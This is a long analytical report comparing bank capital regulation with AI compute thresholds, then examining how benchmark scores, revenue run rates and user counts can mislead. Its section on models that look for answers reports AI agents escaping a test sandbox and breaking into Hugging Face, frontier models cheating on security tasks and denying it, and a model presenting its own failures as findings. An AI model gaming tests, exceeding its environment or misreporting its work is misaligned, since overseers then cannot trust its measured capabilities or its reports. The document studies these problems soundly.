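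However, most countries did not have a leverage requirement in 2006, so the ratio's success in that comparison shows how informative it was when few banks had a reason to manage it. The effect on safe assets that worried the Basel Committee in 1988 also seems to be real. After American regulators relaxed a leverage requirement for the largest banks, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks were using the extra room to buy more government bonds, according to Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*. She supports the change, so her assessment is not neutral, but the response matches the theory. Combining a simple rule with a detailed one seems better than relying on either alone, because a bank that games one may still be constrained by the other.

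These repairs have taken a long time. The Basel Committee agreed on the output floor in 2017, but the EU only began phasing it in eight years later, in 2025, and the UK set January 2027 as its starting date. The United States already had a floor in the Dodd–Frank Act, but its regulators are still working on the rest of the package. They withdrew a controversial 2023 proposal and issued new ones in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). That would be more than a decade after the core standards, as she noted in testimony (summarised in EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). AI regulators could not wait that long to repair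 a compute threshold, because the largest training runs grow almost a hundredfold in three years.

### What carries over to AI

A compute threshold has the same weakness as Basel I, which gave all company loans the same risk weight. The threshold counts all operations equally, so a developer that wants to stay below it will choose those that add the most capability, just as a bank short of capital chose the loans that earned the most. But developers would try to use compute efficiently even without a threshold, whereas a bank might have kept its safest loans under a better rule.

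Distillation resembles the use of conduits, because the EU does not count the parent model's training even though the smaller model benefits from it. Spanish and Portuguese regulators avoided the problem with conduits by giving the guarantees no special treatment. Casper and colleagues' proposal to count the parent's training would do something similar for AI, but it is harder to apply than the rule on guarantees, which cover a stated sum of money. The EU's one-third rule closely resembles the case of the bank that guaranteed loans made by another company, because a model can avoid the extra duties if an outside company does the last part of its training.

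Dissatisfaction with compute thresholds today resembles dissatisfaction with Basel I in the 1990s, and the obvious alternative is similar too. Regulators could look at what a model can do, which its developers know more about than anyone else. The law already relies on developers to some extent. The three American states require risk assessments from them, and the EU's AI Act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute is above the threshold. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

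A developer that rates its model as less dangerous may be able to pay for fewer safeguards or release it sooner. The German study suggests that such ratings could become too low even if nobody falsifies a test. Staff might spend less time trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or might not record an ambiguous result. Neither would leave a false document, so an auditor who only checks whether the developer followed its written procedure would probably miss both.

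No study of AI developers has a design as good as Behn and colleagues', but a similar study may be possible. The company that wants to release a model and other developers that wouldn't profit from its release could all test it for the same dangerous ability. If the releasing company's estimates were consistently lower than the others' across many models, its incentives would be a likely cause. Competitors might exaggerate each other's risks, so the comparison should also include independent testers.

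Outside estimates may discourage banks from underestimating risk, as well as reveal when they do. Only 0.1% of the German companies had a credit rating from an outside agency, but banks underestimated the risk of those companies less. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more careful where a supervisor could compare their figure with someone else's. Regulators can also produce their own estimates, as American regulators do in the annual stress test, which the Federal Reserve (2026) decided in September to make more transparent. Independent tests of even a few AI models, chosen without warning, could make developers more careful with all their models.

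Banks under-reported their trading risk most when they were short of capital. An AI developer might face similar pressure when it is running out of money or a competitor has just released a better model. Illinois's yearly audit could miss a hurried assessment between two visits, and regulators would do better to look more closely at releases made under that pressure.

Regulators could adapt the output floor to use developers' assessments without depending on them entirely. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold could reduce its duties by showing that the model is less dangerous than expected for its compute, but only down to a fixed minimum, such as incident reporting and access for outside testers. Regulators could also add duties for a model below the threshold if its test results were worrying.

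### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks report loans and trades in money, and auditors check these figures against contracts and payments. Developers have no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, and nobody independently checks even their compute figures. The German researchers also had records of thousands of loans, including loans to many companies that had borrowed from more than one bank. Epoch AI's list has only 33 models, so a bias as large as the German banks' might not show up in developers' assessments.

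A bigger difference is that losses eventually reveal how risky a bank's assets were. The trading bank in the earlier example should have exceeded its reported loss on 1% of days but exceeded it on about 3%, and about eight breaches within a year showed that the reported figure was too low. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model contributes to a catastrophe at 1% a year when it is really 3%. The chance of ten years without such a catastrophe is then 74%, compared with 90% if the developer was right. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence of which figure was correct, and nobody would want to wait for more.

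Predictions about more frequent harms are easier to check. If a developer predicts that its safeguards will block 99% of requests for help with fraud, testers can send thousands of such requests and count the failures. Repeated testing gives AI regulators an advantage over bank supervisors, who cannot make the same loan a hundred times to see how often the borrower defaults. Outside testers can run the same AI model as often as they like, provided the developer gives them access to the version it intends to release.

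## How far have leaderboards and launch benchmarks drifted from capability?

Being able to retest an AI model helps regulators only if the results track what the model can do. Public benchmarks are a good place to check this, because developers have competed on them for years with a lot of money at stake.

Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that coding scores regularly appear in launch posts, sales decks and executive briefings. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Investors look at them too. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by that one leaderboard's scores. Scores probably matter most in the days after a launch, when few buyers have used the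 model themselves. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A benchmark score can rise without a matching rise in capability in several ways. One is contamination, which means that the model's training data includes test questions or answers. This can happen by accident, because developers train on much of the public internet, including pages where benchmarks are posted. Developers can also train a model on problems that closely resemble the test, which may or may not teach it something useful. They can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, or improve the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and software used with the model during the test.

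### Choosing the best of many variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, using a formula in which only the difference between two models matters:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

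Every score includes some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose a developer enters n equally good variants and publishes only the top score. If F(x) is the chance that one variant scores below x, the chance that all of them do is F(x)^n, which shrinks as n grows. The table shows how far, on average, the best score exceeds the variants' true score if the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

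| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | If σ is 5 points | If σ is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 points | 25 points |

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million Arena contests and found that some developers were in a position to do this. Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 if the Arena's separate leaderboard for images is included. Google tested 10 between January and March. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models.)

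To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores are within each other's margin of error. The margins were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points and a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a developer that could publish the higher-scoring copy and withdraw the other would still have gained four places.

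The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose themselves. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table's last row with a σ of 5.

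LMArena adds that the gain fades as new votes come in. If a model gets an 11-point bonus from its first 3,000 votes, about 7 points remain after 2,000 more unbiased votes. LMArena said that if a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. This removes most of the effect of luck, although the launch may be over by then.

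New votes do not remove real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that its developers considered about equally good. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and this gap is harder to attribute to luck. LMArena considers it good that the Arena helps developers find their best version. This is reasonable as long as the developer releases that version and its users want the same things as Arena voters.

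Llama 4 did not meet the first of these conditions. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version developers could download. Even if the votes measured the experimental model perfectly, developers could have learned little from its score about the model they were getting.

Developers also get training data from Arena contests, because a company whose model takes part can see what the visitor asked. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all requests. In the researchers' own training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the live Arena could be quite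 different. The experiment is still good evidence that training towards one kind of test can raise a model's score on it without improving the model much elsewhere.

### The coding benchmark that OpenAI retired

In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report from a public software project and has to fix the code. Hidden tests from the same project check the fix. Because some of the tasks were unfair or impossible, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which it published in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted a more reliable test partly for its own assessments of how autonomous its models were becoming. The benchmark soon became a standard figure in launch announcements.

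Eighteen months later, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the score, and it advised other developers to do the same. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

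That share comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If no other tasks were flawed, a model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The leading models scored only about 3 points below that.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6 points. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required but the task did not mention. That detail appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions word for word.

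Flawed tests make a model look less capable than it is, and contamination makes it look more capable. When one model scores 78% and another 81%, the difference could easily be due to how much of the test was in each model's training data.

OpenAI's audit does not suggest that any developer deliberately trained on the answers. The software projects are public, so they would probably have ended up in training data even if nobody had cared about the benchmark. The flawed tests had been in the benchmark from the start. Most of this drift is therefore not a Goodhart effect in the strict sense.

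Competition may have had more to do with how long developers kept using such scores. Ganhotra found that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted evidence of memorisation next to one of the model's coding scores, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 release had a similar footnote. Both companies published the scores anyway. The Decoder, a technology news site, also sees a possible commercial motive for retiring the benchmark, because contamination can make rivals' models look better, especially open-source ones. However, OpenAI named its own model as contaminated too.

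OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation after five months. Even a model that passed every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. The top-scoring model may have done so without memorising anything, because some of the tasks' tests accept incomplete fixes.

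Other benchmarks share SWE-bench's faults. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October and verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The study found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most and least like their training data. Some of that gap may exist because common kinds of problem are easier, so it is only indirect evidence of memorisation.

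### One model with two scores

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models. Each company reported a score on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark: 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A buyer might have concluded that Meta now had the best coding model and that Anthropic was well behind.

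*The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) shows why this would have been a mistake. Companies typically tested their own new model and took their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from each other's announcements, so the four scores did not come from one experiment. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores, but points out that a company can give its own model the newest harness and the most computation while listing an older or less favourable result for a competitor.

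The companies' tables gave some models very different scores on what was supposedly the same test. This happened with OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test that OpenAI cited for GPT-6 Astra, and with AutomationBench.

| Benchmark | Model | Score published by Anthropic | Score published by Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
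| AutomationBench | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta reports a lower score for Anthropic's model than Anthropic does on OSWorld 2.0, but a score nearly twice as high as Anthropic's on AutomationBench. If companies were just skewing the figures in their own favour, Meta's scores for the model should all be lower. A difference in the harness, the time limit or the version of the test seems a more likely explanation than dishonesty.

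A harness can have effects of this size. Marie cites researchers who improved the software around GPT-4 Turbo and raised its score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. The four DeepSWE scores span only 8 points, so a different harness could change their order. Customers benefit from a tuned harness if they get the same one, so tuning isn't necessarily gaming. If they don't, the score is for a product the company doesn't sell.

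Companies now also publish results on their own private benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal software test and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but it gave no results for other companies' models. Ganhotra notes that outsiders cannot check such figures.

### Models that look for the answers

Models themselves have started to exploit tests, sometimes against their developers' wishes. If reinforcement learning rewards a model as much for finding the answer somewhere as for working it out, the model may learn to look for it.

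InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models it had tested on security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

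The security company Dreadnode measured how much this affects scores by giving 22 models the same 23 tasks from the Cybench benchmark under three sets of instructions (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). In each task, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Dreadnode audited all 1,518 attempts using software, an AI judge and human reviewers.

Under neutral instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The share of tasks that they solved properly was therefore

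41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%

Cheating inflated some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one, so 26.1% could underestimate capability.

The neutral instructions also didn't forbid searching the web, and Dreadnode counted looking up a published solution as cheating, so some of the models may just have used the tools they had. The stricter instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, are more revealing. Under them, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the stricter instructions.

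Two earlier audits found far less cheating on the same benchmark, in 0.3% of all logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. Cheating rates evidently depend heavily on which models testers choose, what tools they allow and what they count as cheating.

Cheating rates also differ between models that take the same test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker shows the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. InternetUA reports the rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

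| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Such differences can change a ranking. Suppose one model solves 40% of a benchmark's tasks and never cheats, while another solves 30% and cheats by finding the answers to a quarter of the rest. The weaker model ranks higher, with 47.5%. In September, companies advertised DeepSWE scores for four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated most in Gray Swan's tests. That does not show that it cheated on DeepSWE, but buyers would need to know whether anyone had checked.

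### A test on ordinary work

A model can also earn a legitimate score on a sound benchmark and still disappoint its users. Epoch AI has tested for this by giving models its own staff's work, such as designing charts, analysing data and planning experiments. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks and graded the results against the standard it applies to its employees. A model's score is the share of the requirements it meets, and only a score of 100% would make it acceptable to hand over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

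Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% each. Most benchmarks would not catch the kind of mistakes they made. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

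Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

An index can also give similar totals to models with different strengths. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra topped the index with a record 170 points in mathematics, although it was behind Fable 5.1 in software. Epoch's test on its own work is too small to rank models precisely. If all 11 tasks in the October round counted equally, a 50-point gain on one would raise a model's average by 4.5 points.

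Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness. Developers sometimes train for a benchmark. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones rather than to match a human standard. These design choices would create a gap even if no company used benchmarks in its marketing. The gap had closed on one basic charting task, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work.

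### When rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He is a severe critic, but he has also made the best-known argument in their defence, which is that the ranking of models often carries over to new questions even though their scores often don't.

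For years, researchers compared image-recognition programs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the programs ranked in almost the same order, so the leaders on the old test really were better.

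A later replication, GSM1k, did something similar for language models in 2024. It used new school arithmetic problems written to match GSM8k, a popular benchmark that was probably in many models' training data. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly learned the old ones, but the strongest models lost little. The AutomationBench scores from September 2026 also fit Hardt's argument. Anthropic and Meta published very different figures, but Claude Opus 5 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in both tables.

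Rankings sometimes change, though. Mercor, which sells tests and data to AI developers, has extended GDPval, a public benchmark of professional tasks, with tasks it keeps private.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's private extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | −13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | −22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | −24.2 points |
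| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | −25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | −27.4 points |

Fable 5 ranks last on the public test but first on the private one. Mercor has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable, and its new tasks may be harder or different in kind, so the drops in score do not measure contamination. But harder tasks alone would not explain why Fable 5's score fell about half as much as the others'.

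The ImageNet programs had all learned from the same training photographs, so none benefited from better access to the test. AI companies choose their own training data and harness, and their models cheat at very different rates. Inflating scores by different amounts can reverse a ranking that equal inflation would leave intact, as in the first section's example of three gamed scores. Even a small distortion could also reorder the other four models, which are within 1.5 points of each other on the public GDPval. A ranking that is correct for mathematics may be wrong for software, as it was for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

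Even a correct ranking doesn't show how capable each model is. An employer deciding whether to hand over a task needs to know how often the model will get it wrong, not just that it makes fewer mistakes than its rivals. Legal triggers also depend on the level of ability. Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model that could solve 40% of a security benchmark. A model with the average results in Dreadnode's audit would be covered if officials used its 41.5% pass rate, but not if they counted only the 26.1% it solved without cheating.

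## What do AI revenue, usage and adoption figures measure?

Investors and policymakers also judge AI by how much a developer earns, how many people use its products, how many businesses have adopted AI, and how much of a developer's own work AI now does. Each of these can be counted in several reasonable ways, and the results can differ by a factor of two or more without anyone reporting anything false. These figures still seem more solid than benchmark scores because they count real sales, people and work.

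### Three kinds of revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned in a period by delivering its service, under standard accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Contracted revenue is what customers have agreed to pay in future. Suppose a customer signs a three-year contract on 1 December for $1 million a month. At the end of December, the AI company has recognised $1 million, its run rate from that customer is $12 million, and $35 million is still under contract.

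A run rate assumes that customers will stay and keep spending. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers are free to leave or spend less. The company, however, has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

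Anthropic published its method for calculating its revenue run rate when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). In the filing, Anthropic warns that the result is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it and that holidays can affect it. The figure may also include fees from customers who later turn out to have broken Anthropic's usage policies.

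OpenAI seems to do something similar. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company combines the money from active subscriptions with a yearly projection based on recent usage. But OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini (2026), whose article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* notes that companies sometimes base a run rate on a quarter, a month or a single day.

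A short period of high sales can sharply raise an annualized revenue figure. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that ChatGPT's advertising business was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). If the faster pace lasted one week and the other 51 weeks stayed at the old pace, the business would earn $2.02 billion in a year.

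### From $33 billion to $81 billion

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 47% more than in the second, when it had grown by about 144%. When revenue grows this quickly, the figures depend heavily on the period chosen.

The quarterly totals allow a rough estimate for September alone. If revenue grew by the same percentage every month, monthly growth was the cube root of 1.467, or about 13.6%. July's revenue then follows from

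July × (1 + 1.136 + 1.136²) = $16.96 billion

which gives $4.95 billion for July and $6.39 billion for September. Multiplying September by 12 gives a run rate of about $77 billion. This is a derivation, not a figure that Anthropic reported, and it is probably too high. Ehsan calculates that the run rate on 30 September was about $71 billion. That would fit growth of roughly 5% a month within the quarter, so much of the increase over the second quarter had probably happened by July.

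The table compares several figures for the same company. The recognised revenue for 2025 and the first half of 2026 comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

| Figure for Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Recognised revenue, calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Recognised revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion |
| Recognised revenue, twelve months to 30 September 2026 (derived) | $35.3 billion |
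| Third quarter of 2026 multiplied by four | $67.8 billion |
| Run rate on 30 September 2026 (Ehsan's calculation) | about $71 billion |
| September 2026 multiplied by 12, with even monthly growth (derived) | about $77 billion |
| Run rate on 31 October 2026 (reported by Anthropic) | about $81 billion |

Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which is 42 times its revenue over the twelve months to September but about 19 times its October run rate. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is probably the better guide to next year's revenue. The choice of measure matters less for a company that has stopped growing. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, so annualizing one, two or three months of revenue would give about the same figure.

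### Sales through cloud companies

Many customers buy Anthropic's models through Amazon or Google, which keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30. With gross accounting, the developer reports $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. With net accounting, it reports $70 of revenue and the same profit. Under American accounting rules, the right method depends mainly on which company controls the service before the customer receives it, so developers with different contracts can correctly use different methods.

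In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic's $30 billion run rate was about $8 billion too high. Gizmodo reported that the correction would put Anthropic at $22 billion, behind OpenAI's roughly $24 billion. The newsletter Savvy Monk explains that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI deducts Microsoft's share of sales through Microsoft's cloud. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observes that companies can easily attack each other's figures because private companies reveal so little about their methods.

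Anthropic's S-1 filing confirmed part of the memo's argument. The company reports revenue gross and books the fees that cloud marketplaces keep as an expense, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). But this does not show that the $8 billion is correct. To earn that much, the cloud companies would have to handle almost $27 billion of the $30 billion if they kept 30% of each sale, or $16 billion if they kept half.

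Which company looked larger in April depended on the method, but that is probably no longer true. Reducing Anthropic's October run rate by the same proportion as in the memo gives about $59 billion, still well above OpenAI's $50 billion.

### What Anthropic's filing confirmed and corrected

Before the filing, outsiders could not compare Anthropic's run rates with its accounts. They can now roughly check the run rates against quarterly revenue by assuming even monthly growth, as in the September estimate. The published figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the newsletter Augment Pulse and Gizmodo.

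| Run rate published at the time | Run rate derived from the filed quarterly revenue |
|---|---|
| $9 billion, end of 2025 | $9.2 billion for December |
| $14 billion, February 2026 | $13.9 billion for January |
| More than $30 billion, early April 2026 | $24 billion for March, $33 billion for April |
| $47 billion, late May 2026 | $45 billion for May |

The figures match closely except in April, when growth was so fast that a few weeks made a difference of billions. Anthropic's earlier run rates therefore seem to have been accurate multiples of what it was earning. The check doesn't settle whether revenue should be counted gross or net, because it only compares Anthropic's figures with each other.

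Leaked figures were also close to the filed ones. Augment Pulse had collected press reports of $4.8 billion in revenue for the first quarter and a company forecast of $10.9 billion for the second. The filed figures were $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) gave a third-quarter figure within 1% of the later filing.

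One widely repeated figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue was wrong by more than a factor of two. Your AI Reference (2026), a news digest, cited CNBC for annual revenue of $10 billion, but the filing gives $4.6 billion. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of that year, so somebody probably mistook a run rate for a year's revenue. This kind of error can happen without anyone lying, and it helps a company that is raising money.

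The first version of the filing, on 26 October, gave third-quarter revenue only as "86 times" the $197 million from the last quarter of 2024. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its slower growth, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that 26 days was too little time to prepare full results to the standard such a filing needs, and that readers could work out the figure anyway. Anthropic published the full results in an amendment a week later, which supports him.

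A filing is better evidence than a leak, but some of its figures have been checked more closely than others. American rules require audited annual accounts in this kind of prospectus, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the third-quarter results are unaudited. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, has not vouched for the filing's accuracy, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic has been listed only since November, so it has not yet published its first audited accounts as a public company, which will cover 2026.

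Definitions affect profit as well. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million under standard accounting and an "adjusted" operating income of $2.46 billion. The adjusted figure excludes stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. The figure would be false if those costs were larger than Anthropic said, or if Anthropic excluded other costs without disclosing them. Investors who know the definition can subtract those costs from the adjusted figure. They can't make a similar correction to OpenAI's run rate, even if the company's arithmetic is correct, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its definition.

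The American state laws also use revenue, setting a threshold of $500 million, and whether a company meets it can depend on the period measured. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Anthropic recognised $386 million in 2024, but its fourth-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $788 million. If the law had applied in early 2025, Anthropic would have been below the threshold while describing itself to investors as well above it.

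### Users, accounts and tokens

User counts depend on the period too. A monthly count includes everyone who used a product at least once that month, while a weekly count includes only those who used it that week. Suppose 60 million people use a chatbot every week and another 80 million use it once a month, with their visits spread evenly over four weeks. The chatbot has 80 million weekly users and 140 million monthly users.

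Companies count users over different periods. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app. ChatGPT's monthly figure must have been at least as high as its weekly one, so the gap in monthly users was probably larger than those numbers suggest.

The number of accounts only approximates the number of people using a model. Someone with separate work and home accounts counts twice, while a family that shares a login counts once. People who use a model inside another company's product may not appear in the developer's count, but a company that adds AI summaries to its search engine can count people who never asked for them. A paying customer also means something different to an investor than a free one. Anthropic discloses that the number of customers paying it at least $100,000 rose within a year from more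 than 950 to more than 11,900, which is more informative about its business than a total number of accounts would be.

Token counts measure how much text a model processes, so they are a better guide to the load on data centres than to the number of people served or the value they get. A chatbot might answer a question in 500 tokens. A reasoning model uses 20 times as many if it produces 9,500 tokens of working before giving the same 500-token answer. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens of program code at each of 40 steps processes 2 million tokens, mostly the same text repeated. Developers can also change the count without changing the work, because model families divide text into tokens differently.

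When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than usage. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. An investor may care more about the 47%, but the 52% may be more useful to someone who wants to know how quickly AI is spreading.

### How many businesses use AI?

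Survey estimates of business adoption differ even more than user counts. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about AI every two weeks. It used to ask whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, so many firms that used a chatbot for emails or marketing could reasonably answer no. Late in 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. Most of that jump was due to the wording, so a chart that joins the two series overstates the growth in adoption.

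The consultancy McKinsey got a far higher figure in its 2025 survey, in which 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. The survey covered about 2,000 people in 105 countries, many of them at large companies. McKinsey sells advice about AI and benefits from the impression that everyone else has already adopted it. But much of the gap could come from who was surveyed, even if their answers were unbiased.

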